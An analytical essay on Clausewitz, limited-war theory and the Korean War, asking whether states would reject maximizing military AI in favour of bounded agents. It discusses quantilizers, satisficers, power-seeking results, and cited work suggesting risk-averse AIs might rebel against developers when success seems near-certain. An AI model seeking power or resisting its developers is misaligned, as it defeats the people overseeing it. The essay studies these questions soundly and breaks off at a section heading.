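# Limited War, Political Control of Force, and Whether States Would Reject Maximizing Military AI

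## Clausewitz on war as an instrument of policy

Limited war is war for an aim short of the enemy's overthrow, usually with limits on weapons, targets or area as well. It rests on the older idea that war is a tool of politics and that political leaders decide what force is for and how far it goes. Artificial intelligence systems can now help plan operations and pick targets, and some designs would pursue as much military advantage as possible, however much they already had. Would states that treat war as a political tool refuse such systems, or would they want them as soon as national survival seemed to be at stake?

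The classic statement of the political view is in *On War*, by Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831). Clausewitz was a Prussian officer who was held captive by the French after Prussia's defeat in 1806, served with the Russians against Napoleon in 1812, and later directed the war academy in Berlin. He died before finishing the book and considered only its first chapter complete. His widow, Marie von Clausewitz, began publishing his papers in 1832. Readers have drawn opposite policies from the book, but it has clearly influenced officers. According to Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works*, the US Naval War College adopted it as a key text in 1976, followed by the Air Force college in 1978 and the Army college in 1981. Commentators have judged the 2026 war on Iran by the book's standard.

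### The push toward the extreme

Clausewitz begins by comparing war to a duel. He defines war as violence used "to compel our opponent to fulfil our will". Force is the means and the enemy's submission is the object, and to secure submission each side must first disarm the other. He argues that if two belligerents followed only this definition, three interactions between them would each drive both sides to escalate.

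The first concerns force. If one side uses force without regard to bloodshed and the other holds back, the first side gains the upper hand. The other must match it or lose, and only the opponent's force limits what each side will do. Clausewitz thought that the mistakes that come from kindness are the worst in war, and that it would be absurd to build a "principle of moderation" into the theory of war itself.

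In the second interaction, each side has to aim to disarm the other completely. Partial success is never safe, because an enemy who still has his weapons may recover and dictate terms. Clausewitz writes, "As long as the enemy is not defeated, he may defeat me".

The third concerns effort. A belligerent must fit its effort to the enemy's power of resistance, which Clausewitz treats as a product of two factors:

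resistance = available means × strength of will

Planners can estimate the enemy's means roughly from numbers. The enemy's will is harder to estimate because they can only infer it from the strength of the enemy's motives. The enemy's power of resistance is the product of the two, so an error about will produces a proportional error in the estimate of resistance. For example (the figure is not Clausewitz's), if the enemy is twice as determined as planners assumed, they need twice the effort. So each side adds to its means until it has the advantage, the other does the same, and the cycle repeats.

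The end point of this reasoning is usually called absolute war, the theoretical case in which each side drives the other to the utmost use of force. Bassford (2022), in *Clausewitz's Categories of War and the Supersession of 'Absolute War'*, argues that Clausewitz had dropped the term. It appears only in the first half of Book VIII, which Bassford takes to be an early draft, while the revised first chapter contrasts an ideal war with real ones. Most scholars treat absolute war and ideal war as the same idea, which Bassford thinks is a serious mistake. His objection does not affect the three interactions, because they belong to the revised chapter.

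### Why real wars stop short

Clausewitz then says that the human mind would hardly submit to this argument. War would reach the extreme only if it broke out suddenly, with no connection to the two states' earlier dealings, consisted of one decisive blow or several at the same moment, and produced a final result, with no political aftermath to reckon with. Real wars meet none of these conditions. Governments know something of each other and judge an opponent by what he is and does. They also cannot use all their strength at once. An army can march tomorrow, but a country's fortresses, rivers and population cannot all enter the fight together, and allies join when it suits them, often after the war has begun. Finally, the losers often regard defeat as a passing evil that later politics may repair.

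Under these conditions, the interaction between the two sides can also lead them to do less. Whatever one side leaves undone out of weakness gives the other an objective reason to limit its own efforts. Readers can easily miss this because the chapter is better known for its account of escalation.

In many wars, the armies have spent most of their time doing nothing. In strict logic this should not happen, because if waiting helps one commander it must hurt the other, who ought to attack at once. Clausewitz gives two reasons why it does. First, he considers defence the stronger form of fighting, so a side favoured by the present moment may still be too weak to give up the advantage of defending. Second, commanders know their own position but have only uncertain reports of the enemy's, and they tend to overestimate the enemy's strength, which makes them wait. In the same chapter, Clausewitz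 argues that ignorance of the enemy also leads each side to prepare more heavily.

Clausewitz uses the term "friction" for the many small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. He compares it to the end of a day's journey, when a traveller who expected an easy ride finds no fresh horses, then hills and bad roads, then darkness. In the field, fog hides the enemy, or rain turns a battalion's three-hour march into one of eight. An army consists of individuals, even the least important of whom can cause a delay.

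Most of these limits, such as bad roads, poor information and a dislike of great exertion, restrain a war whether or not the government wants it restrained. This matters for military AI, which engineers build largely to get rid of slowness and ignorance. The political judgement of what a war is worth is a different kind of limit, because someone has to make it.

### The political object and the scale of effort

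The political object is the political result a state fights for. Clausewitz argues that once the law of the extreme loses its force, this object becomes the standard for both the military aim and the amount of effort. The less a state demands of its enemy, the less the enemy will resist and the less the state needs to prepare. A government will also give up a small object more readily. He uses this to explain why wars range from extermination down to an army that merely stands and watches. In *Absolute and Real War*, the second chapter of Book VIII, he advises that no one should start a war without first asking what he means to attain by it and in it. The answer determines the means and energy of the whole war, down to its smallest operations.

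The same reasoning yields a stopping rule. Nielsen (2001), in *Political Control Over the Use of Force*, a study by a US Army officer then teaching at West Point, quotes the passage in which Clausewitz states it: when the effort costs more than the object is worth, the state must renounce the object and make peace. If *V* is the value of the object and *C* the cost of the effort, in size and duration, then war makes sense only while

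*C* ≤ *V*

A modern economist would want to count only future costs, but the passage does not make that distinction. The larger difficulty is determining *V*, the value of the political object. Clausewitz warns that the same object may matter to one people and not to another, and that a trivial quarrel between two hostile nations can set off a violent reaction. The object may also change during the war. Nielsen notes that Clausewitz agreed with Napoleon that working out the right means could take a genius like Newton's.

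The rule does not always favour doing less. For Nielsen, the Clausewitzian test of a good strategy is whether it achieves the political result at the lowest cost, and a state can fail it by doing too much or too little. Clausewitz praised Frederick the Great's campaign of 1760 for its restraint, which suited the ruler of a small state with modest resources. He also praised Napoleon, who pursued great objectives with a mobilised nation behind him. The Prussians and Austrians who used limited methods against Napoleon in 1805, 1806 and 1809 misjudged the kind of war they were in and met with disaster.

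In a notice of July 1827 Clausewitz divided wars into two kinds. In one, the object is to overthrow the enemy, either to destroy him politically or to disarm him and impose a peace. In the other, it is only to take some territory on his frontier, which can be kept or traded away at the settlement. One kind can shade into the other, but he wanted their different tendencies kept apart. Twentieth-century theorists took up the second kind and gave it the name "limited war". Bassford complains that American officers now use the phrase for any war that requires few resources. Bassford's students almost all call the 1989 invasion of Panama limited, although the United States destroyed Panama's armed forces, occupied the country and jailed its leader. By the 1827 division it was a war of overthrow. A state can use an inexpensive weapon, or one that spares its soldiers, for an unlimited aim just as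 well as for a limited one.

### Control without moderation

Clausewitz argues that the more powerful the motives for war, and the more they affect the whole existence of a people, the closer war comes to its abstract form and the more nearly its military and political ends coincide. Nielsen finds this reasoning taken furthest in Clausewitz's chapter on arming the population, where he writes that a nation on "the brink of an abyss will try to save itself by any means". She concludes that he expected few limits on means once survival was at stake.

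Both opponents and advocates of unlimited weapons can therefore cite Clausewitz's stopping rule accurately, with the advocates assuming a larger *V*.

*On War* does not support the view that politicians restrain and generals escalate, so that firm political control is itself the limit. In the chapter of Book VIII that Bibliomania hosts in English, Clausewitz calls it contrary to common sense to put the political point of view below the military one, because policy declared the war and war is only its instrument. He can conceive of politics ending when war begins only in "wars of life and death, from pure hatred", and he adds at once that real wars are expressions of policy. On this reading, a war for survival is as political as a frontier skirmish, and the two differ in what the politicians order.

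Political subordination means that political leaders decide what force is for and how far it goes, but they may not choose moderation. Nielsen's examples of leaders who closely controlled their armed forces include Hitler, who overrode his generals while waging a war of conquest; Lincoln, who took an active part in running the Civil War; and Kennedy, who followed the details of the 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba while trying to avoid a nuclear war. Civilians can also want to go further than soldiers do. Nielsen recalls the political scientist Samuel Huntington's argument that American civilians embraced total victory in the Second World War, against the more cautious instincts of the military profession. Clausewitz knew that governments could serve vanity or private interest, but he left bad policy out of his theory and chose to treat policy as the representative of the whole community.

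Nielsen's most relevant point for AI is her doubt that everyone's aims converge when the stakes are highest, since leaders may disagree about what they are trying to preserve. In an essay of 1818 Clausewitz defended the Landwehr, Prussia's regional militia, as a protection against invasion. He conceded that an armed population also made revolution more likely, and Prussian conservatives would rather have abolished the militia than run that risk. They were prepared to give up military strength, even in a matter of national survival, because they feared the consequences at home. A government that doubted its control over a powerful AI system might reason the same way.

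### Maximizing and bounded agents

A maximizing agent is an AI system that keeps seeking more of what it is scored on, no matter how much it already has, unless something outside the system stops it. Suppose an air force scores a strike-planning system on the number of enemy missile launchers destroyed. Once ninety of a hundred launchers are gone, the system proposes strikes on the other ten. It then proposes strikes on barns that each have a one-in-twenty chance of hiding a spare, because each strike still adds a little to the expected score.

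A bounded agent is an AI system that stops at a set limit on its goal, effort or permitted means. The same air force might tell such a system to keep one bridge closed for three days, with at most six sorties and no targets on the far bank. The system stops planning once the bridge is down and likely to stay down for the three days.

The maximizing agent is much like the belligerent in the opening pages of *On War*, for whom more force is always better than less, and it lacks most of what slows human belligerents down. Whether an agent is maximizing or bounded is a separate question from whether it is obedient. A maximizing system may follow every order it receives, and a government may want the behaviour described above. A bounded system can still serve in an all-out war.

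### Whether advanced AI would change the nature of war

Writers disagree about how much of Clausewitz's account would survive very capable machines. The dispute concerns what he called a trinity, the three tendencies present in every war: violence and hatred, which he linked mainly with the people; chance, which he linked with the commander and his army; and subordination to policy, which he linked with the government. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, replies to the strategist Baptiste Alloui-Cros, who had argued that AI leaves the trinity intact. In Compagnoni's summary, Alloui-Cros holds that AI is a tool that shortens timeframes but cannot make complex decisions, that it carries human biases and works on human problems, and that war remains a human activity whose course people can choose. Compagnoni thought this was probably right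 for the AI systems of the time. The point about complex decisions fits the narrow systems of 2023 better than the general-purpose agents of 2026.

Compagnoni's own argument concerns machines that far surpass people. Human commanders have limited minds and settle for decisions that are good enough. A superintelligent commander would face almost no friction, though Compagnoni grants that perfect knowledge is impossible because small errors grow in complex systems. War might then approach "war by algebra", which Clausewitz dismissed, where comparing the two sides' strengths settles the contest. Two perfectly rational machine commanders might even agree on the likely result of a battle and each destroy its own forces accordingly, without fighting. This arrangement fails if a passionate human is in charge of either side. Compagnoni also openly speculates about conscious machines that live in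 permanent fear for their existence.

Compagnoni's point about policy requires only that the machines be very capable, not that they have consciousness or purposes of their own. A state whose enemy can attack without pause must be ready to respond without pause, and escalation may speed up without anyone deciding that it should. Programmers can build policy limits into the system beforehand, but Compagnoni thinks policy would still have a smaller role once the fighting started.

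This part of the argument is hard to dismiss because its premise comes from Clausewitz himself. He says war stays subject to a guiding intelligence because it does not go off in a single discharge and lasts long enough for someone to redirect it. That would no longer hold if a war were too short to redirect. Alloui-Cros would presumably answer that people still choose how to use the tool. They do, and a government can order pauses and limits that no longer occur naturally. But it would have to order them before the war and accept the risk that its enemy had not done the same.

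Two conflicting predictions follow from *On War*. The first is that states will reject maximizing AI, because force must serve a bounded political end, and a system that always seeks more will eventually sacrifice more than that end is worth. If this is right, we should see governments setting limits on such systems for political reasons and keeping to them even when doing so becomes a disadvantage. The second is that existential stakes will remove the bound on force. When leaders believe that the survival of their state or regime depends on the outcome, almost no sacrifice outweighs the political object, and they will not want to be the side that uses less vigour.

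Both could be true, the first in small wars and the second in major ones. But even then, a government acquires its weapons before it knows which kind of war it will have to fight, and the war it fears most may decide what it buys. The evidence has to come from cases in which a limit came under strain, and in each case it matters who set the limit and whether it held.

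## Why a limited aim does not by itself produce a limited agent

The prediction that states will reject maximizing AI assumes that a limited political aim leads to limited force. Robert Osgood, one of the founders of modern limited-war theory, held something close to this view. Warrington (1994) quotes him in *The American Approach to Limited War*, an essay for the US National War College: "The decisive limitation upon war is the limitation of the objectives of war." Governments that choose a modest aim usually also care about their soldiers, their budgets and the danger of a larger war, and these concerns limit the force they use even if nobody writes them down. But a government may give an AI agent the aim without these concerns.

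### How the theorists thought wars stay limited

In his late-1960s encyclopedia article *Limited War*, Osgood wrote that limited wars end in a bargain between the belligerents. He conceded that limitation is a matter of degree and perspective, since a war can be limited for a great power and nearly total for the small state it is fighting.

Osgood did not think such wars would stay limited on their own. He attributed the restraint of mid-eighteenth-century warfare to modest ends, a rough balance among about five major states, expensive and unreliable troops, and ruling classes that shared a respect for the laws of war. He did not credit technology, which differed little from that of the more violent periods before and after. Napoleon's mass conscription and appeals to national feeling removed many of these conditions. Osgood wrote that advocates of limited war in the nuclear age believed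 governments had to create the limits deliberately.

Osgood, Henry Kissinger and William Kaufmann opposed massive retaliation, the Eisenhower administration's policy of relying on nuclear weapons to deter small aggressions as well as large ones. As Warrington recounts, they argued that an enemy would not believe such a threat over a minor provocation, and that a government able to imagine only total victory could not pursue a lesser one. Kissinger, then an academic, complained in his 1956 essay *Force and Diplomacy in the Nuclear Age* that Americans answered each Soviet advance with a more fearful weapon, although leaders grow more reluctant to use weapons as the weapons become more powerful. In 1961 the Kennedy administration adopted the critics' alternative, building up conventional and special forces and even planning for a nuclear exchange confined to military targets. Stephen Rosen later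 criticised the theorists for neglecting how limited wars are fought.

Osgood's maxim about objectives has exceptions in both directions. The invasion of Panama achieved a sweeping aim with limited effort, and so, in Warrington's account, did the nineteenth-century war in which the United States took more than half of Mexico's territory. Modest intentions can also lead to a very large war. Osgood says that no government deliberately undertook the First World War as a general war. He attributes it to miscalculation, alliance commitments, rigid mobilisation plans and weak civilian control. He adds that Japan regarded Pearl Harbor as a limited preventive attack.

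Osgood later put more weight on the restraints themselves, defining limited war as one in which adversaries bargain through graduated military responses "within the boundaries of contrived mutual restraints" (quoted in Kawamura 2016, *Limited War and Escalation*). Kawamura, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, separates escalation in intensity, in area and participants, and in duration. Of six American wars and interventions since 1950, he finds that only the 1991 Gulf War avoided all three, and it is also the only one he counts as a success. Six cases coded by one author cannot prove much, but his categories show how a single limit can fail. A commander, or an AI agent, who may not use heavier weapons can still widen the war or prolong it.

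### Limits that both sides can recognise

Each side also has to know where the other will stop. The economist Thomas Schelling took up this problem in a 1957 article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Enemies at war can seldom negotiate openly and have little reason to trust each other's promises, but Schelling (1980) argued that they can still settle on shared limits through their conduct. He called this tacit bargaining.

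He tried the idea on small, informal samples of people. In one puzzle, two commanders who cannot communicate are each given a map with a river on it, and each draws the line that their troops will occupy. The troops will clash if the lines either overlap or leave a gap. More than half of the players on each side drew their line exactly along the river, while the 15 who did not produced 14 different lines. Those who chose the river did so because they expected the other commander to choose it, even though it might have given one side the better half of the map.

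Schelling concluded that a tacit limit must differ in kind from the alternatives, because enemies cannot silently agree on a point along a scale. The belligerents of the Second World War kept to the simple rule of "no gas". "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. A rule that allowed gas only to defenders might have been fairer, but neither side could have counted on the other to guess it. The limits in Korea, such as a river frontier and a ban on atomic weapons, also differed in kind from the alternatives.

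He also concluded that the parties must put up with limits that hurt them. One side may have to accept a limited defeat that it could have avoided by breaking the rules first, because once the old rules are gone nobody can be sure of finding new ones in time. Small violations are harder to deal with. Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, compared them to the behaviour of a child whose parents have told him not to go into the water. He puts in only his feet, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Halperin (1963), in *The limiting process in the Korean war*, likewise studied limits as something that belligerents work out during the fighting.

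A maximizing agent fits this account badly. An agent scored on its chance of success treats the far bank of the river as just more ground, worth crossing to whenever that raises the chance. It can learn that crossing provokes the enemy, and it will hold back if the provocation makes success less likely. But it has no reason to accept a limited defeat while an option with a better chance of success remains.

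### A worked example

Consider an invented case in which a government wants to hold a disputed border line. It has three options. General war here means a war that draws in the major powers, and even the most violent option leads to one only some of the time. The government values each option as follows:

net value = (chance of success × worth of the aim) − (chance of general war × cost of general war) − direct cost

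| Option | Chance of success | Chance of general war | Direct cost | Aim worth 100, general war costs 1,000 | Aim worth 10,000, general war costs 1,000 | Aim worth 10,000, general war costs 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the line | 0.80 | 0.01 | 10 | 60 | 7,980 | 7,790 |
| Strike across the border | 0.90 | 0.10 | 20 | −30 | 8,880 | 6,980 |
| All-out war | 0.97 | 0.40 | 40 | −343 | 9,260 | 1,660 |

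When the aim is worth 100, holding the line gives 80 − 10 − 10 = 60, and the other two options are worse than doing nothing. An agent scored only on the chance of success uses only the first column of figures, so it chooses all-out war. Its aim is limited to a single line on a map, but its scoring doesn't specify how much an extra chance of holding that line is worth, so it will accept any loss to get one.

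An engineer might try to fix the score by counting every general war as a failure. If the two chances are independent, the scores become 0.792 for holding the line, 0.810 for striking and 0.582 for all-out war. The agent no longer chooses all-out war, but it still strikes across the border. Under this score, a general war is no worse than losing the line, but the government considers it ten times worse.

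If the aim is worth 10,000, perhaps because the state's survival depends on holding the line, all-out war becomes the government's best choice too. But a general war might also threaten the state's survival. If the harm from such a war is 20,000, holding the line is again the government's best choice. The agent scored on success picks all-out war in all three cases, though it is the government's best choice in only one.

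With stakes this high, the direct losses hardly matter, and the decision depends on how the aim's value compares with the harm of a general war. Striking is better than holding once the aim's value exceeds about nine-tenths of that harm, but all-out war is better than striking only when the value exceeds about 4.3 times that harm. So leaders can believe their survival is at stake and still want a bounded agent, unless they consider defeat several times worse than a general war.

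The example assumes that more force brings more risk. The political scientist Robert Powell described the same trade-off in a 2012 lecture at Columbia University, *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power*. But Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that decisive force can lower the risk, because a short war leaves less time for accidents. In his model *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *n* is the rate at which accidents or loss of control turn the fighting nuclear, and *α* sets how quickly the war ends by conventional means. Then

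chance of a nuclear exchange = *n* / (*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

With the invented values *n* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.25, the chances of success in the table give nuclear risks of about 6.0, 3.5 and 1.2 per cent, so the strongest option has both the highest chance of success and the lowest nuclear risk. Schram uses this reasoning to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so quickly. His model omits deliberate nuclear attack and wars over survival, and he leaves for later research whether a heavier first strike might itself raise the risk. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), some scholars hold that nuclear powers can use conventional force for limited objectives, while others hold that nobody can reliably control the escalation. Because this dispute is unsettled, a government has to judge the risk case by case, but an agent scored only on success would choose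 all-out war whichever side was right.

### Stopping at "good enough"

One remedy is to build an agent that stops once its result is acceptable. Herbert Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing". *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) recounts that he wanted a model of rational choice suited to the information and computing power real organisms have. The simplest satisficer takes the first option it finds that passes a threshold.

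Suppose the border agent considers its options from least to most violent and takes the first whose chance of success meets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, it holds the line. At 0.85 it strikes across the border, and at 0.95 it goes to all-out war. At 0.98 no option qualifies, so the designers must decide beforehand what it does in that case. The search order also matters, because an agent with a threshold of 0.75 that considered all-out war first would accept it. Whoever sets the threshold and the search order is therefore making a political decision, perhaps without realising it.

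A satisficer may also build or employ a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to pass a threshold. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the "quantilizer" partly to avoid this. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks them by expected value, and picks at random from a top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, states that an agent drawing from the top tenth is guaranteed to have an expected cost at most ten times that of the original distribution.

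In the border dispute, this guarantee still allows a risk of general war that few governments would accept. Suppose human staff officers would hold the line 90 per cent of the time, strike 9 per cent of the time and choose all-out war 1 per cent of the time. Their chance of causing a general war is 2.2 per cent. A quantilizer that ranks the options by chance of success and draws from the top tenth never holds the line. It strikes 90 per cent of the time and chooses all-out war 10 per cent of the time, which raises the chance of general war to 13 per cent. That is within Taylor's bound and well below the maximizer's 40 per cent. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and a war consists of many decisions. Over ten independent decisions like this one, the chance of at least one general war would be about 75 per cent, against about 20 per cent for the officers.

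Quantilizing also needs a trustworthy set of ordinary actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely safe. Records of past crises may contain a larger share of harmful actions, and a new kind of war might have few ordinary actions to copy. *Embedded Agency* also warns that some failures appear only when an optimizer becomes powerful, partly because adversaries wait until testing is over before they manipulate it. An agent's good behaviour in minor incidents would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave in a major war.

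Alexander Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) raises a more general doubt. It extends a formal result about power-seeking to satisficing agents, which accept any outcome above a set threshold. For most goals in a broad class, these agents tend to prefer the larger set of possible outcomes, and holding on to power usually keeps more outcomes within reach. However, the result is about what holds across many possible goals, and a military would choose its goal deliberately. The result shows that a threshold alone does not guarantee safety, but it does not establish how a particular system with a carefully chosen goal would behave.

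Another approach limits how much an agent values additional resources. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. This would help against an agent that wanted ever more territory, but less against one that wanted to be ever more certain of one small gain. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their agents still compare probabilities and would rebel against their developers if success were nearly certain. They also warn that an overly risk-averse agent would steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. The border agent makes a similar mistake when it starts an all-out war to raise its chance of success from 0.80 to 0.97.

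Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses satisficers and quantilizers, which make an agent optimize less strongly, but predicts that they would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more optimistic about "bounded autonomy", in which a system carries out a well-defined task with fixed resources, because most useful work does not require full independence. It also describes training that rewards an agent when an overseer approves of its plan, whatever the later outcome, and reports that this prevented some cheating in coding tasks. Both ideas resemble the restrictions on means and the close political supervision that the limited-war theorists wanted. An air force that allows six sorties against one bridge is using bounded autonomy, and it does not have to solve the harder problem of writing a score that weighs every danger correctly.

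DeepMind's estimate concerns commercial and scientific work, where a slightly weaker system is somewhat less convenient or profitable, but in war an enemy may exploit the difference in capability.

### When the other side uses a maximizing agent

Suppose the enemy puts a maximizing agent in charge of its operations, and the agent pushes across the border. The government's chances get worse, and it faces some danger of general war whatever it does. The new figures are also invented, and the direct costs are unchanged.

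| Option | Chance of success | Chance of general war | Aim worth 100, general war costs 1,000 | Aim worth 10,000, general war costs 1,000 | Aim worth 10,000, general war costs 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the line | 0.50 | 0.20 | −160 | 4,790 | 990 |
| Strike across the border | 0.75 | 0.27 | −215 | 7,210 | 2,080 |
| All-out war | 0.90 | 0.50 | −450 | 8,460 | −1,040 |

With a small aim, every option is now worse than conceding the line, provided that the concession ends the danger. Under Clausewitz's stopping rule, the government would give up the object and suffer the limited defeat that Schelling described. In the last column, where the aim and the harm from general war are both very large, the government's best choice changes from holding the line to striking across the border, even though its values have not changed. The danger of general war is already present, so striking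 adds less to it than before, and holding the line no longer works well. A bounded government can therefore have sound reasons to abandon its own limit when its enemy has no limit.

The concession may also fail to end the danger. In Schelling's account, an army can retreat to a river because both sides expect the advance to stop there. If the advancing side's agent always seeks more, the defenders have no reason to expect it to stop at the river, and they may fight for something small that they would otherwise have given up. Much depends on whether the advancing side's leaders can still halt the agent and whether the defenders can tell that they can. Schelling thought an announcement by one side might be enough, since the limit it sets can guide both sides if the other side has clearly heard it.

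A government might even want its enemy to believe that it has a maximizing agent. Schelling observed that a state may refuse to discuss limits in advance because the prospect of an unlimited war deters the other side. Similarly, in Powell's model of nuclear brinkmanship, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute. Schelling illustrated the danger of refusing to discuss limits with two people in an aeroplane who may have to parachute out. If one refuses to discuss where they would meet on the ground, the other will be more careful with the plane. But if the plane fails anyway, they may never find each other.

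Schelling did not claim that his theory could predict how often enemies would find a limit soon enough. He thought all his analysis was less persuasive than the facts that the Korean War had stayed limited and that the belligerents of the Second World War had not used gas.

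## The Korean War and the dismissal of MacArthur

Schelling thought the Korean War showed that enemies could keep a war limited without a formal agreement. His argument assumed that each government could keep its own forces within the limits it had chosen, which the American government struggled to do in Korea.

Japan ruled Korea until 1945, when the Soviet Union and the United States divided the country at the 38th parallel. Each half acquired a government that wanted to rule the whole. On 25 June 1950 North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval. The UN Security Council, which the Soviet delegate was boycotting, asked member states to help repel the attack, and the United States took charge of the UN force. General Douglas MacArthur commanded it from Tokyo and took his orders from President Harry Truman through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the American armed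 services.

### Three aims in eleven months

The UN command's initial military objective was to "repel the armed attack" and restore peace in the area, according to *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea*, a State Department draft (Allison and Emmerson, 1950). Nobody had settled whether UN forces would cross the 38th parallel. Truman told reporters on 13 July that he would decide when he had to, and the next day Secretary of State Acheson (1950) warned the embassy in Korea against public statements that might prejudge the matter. MacArthur had already told visiting generals that he meant to destroy the North Korean army, not just drive it back, and might need to occupy the whole North.

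The UN had favoured a united, independent Korea since 1947. In September the staff of the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, drafted *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea*, which Lay (1950) circulated. The draft recommended uniting Korea by force only if the UN could do so "without substantial risk of general war". The staff thought this condition unlikely to hold, since the Soviet Union would probably not give up the North passively. The Joint Chiefs objected that the fighting would have to continue north of the parallel in any case. On 11 September Truman approved a version that included their views.

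Four days later MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front, and within two weeks the invading army had collapsed. On 27 September the Joint Chiefs sent him a new directive, reproduced in *Crossing the Parallel*, a chapter of the US Army's official history on Korean War Online. His objective was now "the destruction of the North Korean Armed Forces". He could cross the parallel provided that no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered the North and neither country had announced that it would send them or threatened to oppose him there. The UN General Assembly tacitly confirmed this authority on 7 October, according to Korean War Online. Slantchev (2014) judges in the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that a war of liberation had become one of conquest and unification.

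China had been warning since late September that it would fight if American troops entered the North. Read literally, the directive made such a threat a reason to stop. But Washington discounted the warnings, and on 9 October the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that if major Chinese units appeared unannounced, he should fight on as long as he thought he had a reasonable chance of success. Soon afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry publicly declared that the Chinese people could not "stand idly by". Korean War Online reports that some 80,000 Chinese troops crossed the Yalu River from Manchuria, in north-eastern China, into Korea between 14 October and 1 November. In late November the Chinese attacked in force and drove the UN army back below the parallel.

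By the spring of 1951 the front was roughly back where the war had begun, and the United States had returned to roughly its original aim. The policy Truman approved in May, *United States Objectives, Policies and Courses of Action in Asia* (Lay, 1951), kept a united Korea as an ultimate objective, to be pursued only by political means. For the present, the United States would seek an armistice with a boundary no further south than the 38th parallel, and would fight on "without commitment to unify Korea by military force". Slantchev estimates that more than four-fifths of American casualties came after the decision to cross the parallel. The government gave up the larger aim roughly as Clausewitz's stopping rule requires, but only after the fighting had shown what unifying Korea by force would take.

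### How the limit near the border gave way

The September draft stated that UN forces other than South Koreans should "in no circumstances" operate along the Manchurian border or in the province next to the Soviet Union. The directive of 27 September made this a restriction "as a matter of policy". On 17 October MacArthur moved the limit of advance for forces other than South Koreans to within 40 miles of Manchuria. A week later he abolished the limit and ordered all his forces north as fast as they could.

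The Joint Chiefs asked MacArthur for his reasons, adding that his action was "a matter of some concern here". Korean War Online's *Signs of Victory* recounts that he replied that the South Koreans were too weak to take the border area alone. He pointed out that the directive had not forbidden the use of other troops, but had only stated that, as a matter of policy, they should not be used. He also cited a message of 30 September from the new secretary of defense, George Marshall, who wanted him to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" north of the parallel, and he claimed to have covered the whole subject with Truman at their meeting on Wake Island. Nobody else there recorded any such discussion. The Joint Chiefs let MacArthur's order stand, although General Collins, the Army's chief of staff, later cited it to the Senate as a violation of orders.

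MacArthur's order did not cause the Chinese intervention, because Chinese divisions had begun crossing the Yalu ten days earlier. His advance spread American troops out in front of the Chinese forces and probably made the defeat worse. But China objected to American troops entering North Korea at all, which Truman had authorised.

Washington intervened more firmly in November, when MacArthur ordered bombers to destroy the bridges over the Yalu. He mentioned the plan only in a routine teleconference. His air commander, General Stratemeyer, thought it important enough to message the Air Force in Washington separately, and his message arrived about three and a half hours before take-off. Officials consulted one another, telephoned Truman, and sent the order to postpone with an hour and twenty minutes to spare.

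MacArthur suspended the raid "under the gravest protest that I can make". Two days after advising the Joint Chiefs against hasty conclusions about China, he told them that the troops pouring over the bridges threatened his command with destruction. Truman had said he would approve the bombing only if MacArthur's forces faced a serious and immediate threat. He gave way and allowed attacks on the Korean ends of the bridges. The attacks achieved little, because the bombers had cut only four of the twelve bridges by the end of the month, and by then the river was freezing over.

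On the day of MacArthur's protest, American intelligence agencies warned that each side might keep adding forces to counter the other until the situation got out of control. This kind of escalation is close to Clausewitz's third interaction. The Joint Chiefs suggested that MacArthur's mission might have to change, and later that he might stop short of the Yalu. He rejected both ideas, and they did not insist.

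### What each side left alone

| Limit | Who kept it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on Chinese or Soviet territory | United States and its allies | Held as policy, though by November 1950 American pilots had attacked targets across the border by mistake at least three times |
| No atomic weapons | United States | Held, though Eisenhower warned in December 1952 that the United States would use them unless the war ended |
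| Only South Korean ground troops near the northern border | United States | MacArthur lifted it in October 1950 |
| No open Soviet part in the fighting | Soviet Union | Soviet pilots fought in secret |
| No formal Chinese entry into the war | China | China called its troops volunteers |
| No sustained air attack on the UN's ports in South Korea or its bases in Japan | China and the Soviet Union | Held |

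The ban on attacking Manchuria made American bombers more vulnerable. General O'Donnell, who commanded them, told the Senate that they had only one course to the main bridges that did not cross the border. The Chinese knew this and lined up their guns beneath it. Fighters took off from Manchurian airfields, attacked the bombers and returned across the border, where American pilots could not follow. The Joint Chiefs wanted to let the pilots chase them six or eight miles into Manchuria, and Marshall agreed, but the administration would not act without its allies and never gave permission.

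Stalin was at least as careful. According to Slantchev, Stalin kept Soviet ships out of the war zone and refused China air cover for its crossing of the Yalu, in breach of their treaty. Slantchev says Soviet pilots secretly arrived in 1951, although Soviet-built jets were fighting American aircraft from November 1950. The secrecy let the Soviet and American governments avoid treating the air battles as a war between them.

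These restraints developed more through conduct than through announcements. In a September 1950 broadcast, reported in Papers Past's *No War Unless Russia Wills*, Truman said he did not want a general war and hoped the Chinese people would not be misled into fighting. In mid-November he said publicly that the United States had never intended to carry the war into China. MacArthur's army was advancing on the Yalu at the time, so the Chinese had little reason to trust this assurance.

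### A limited war for the great powers

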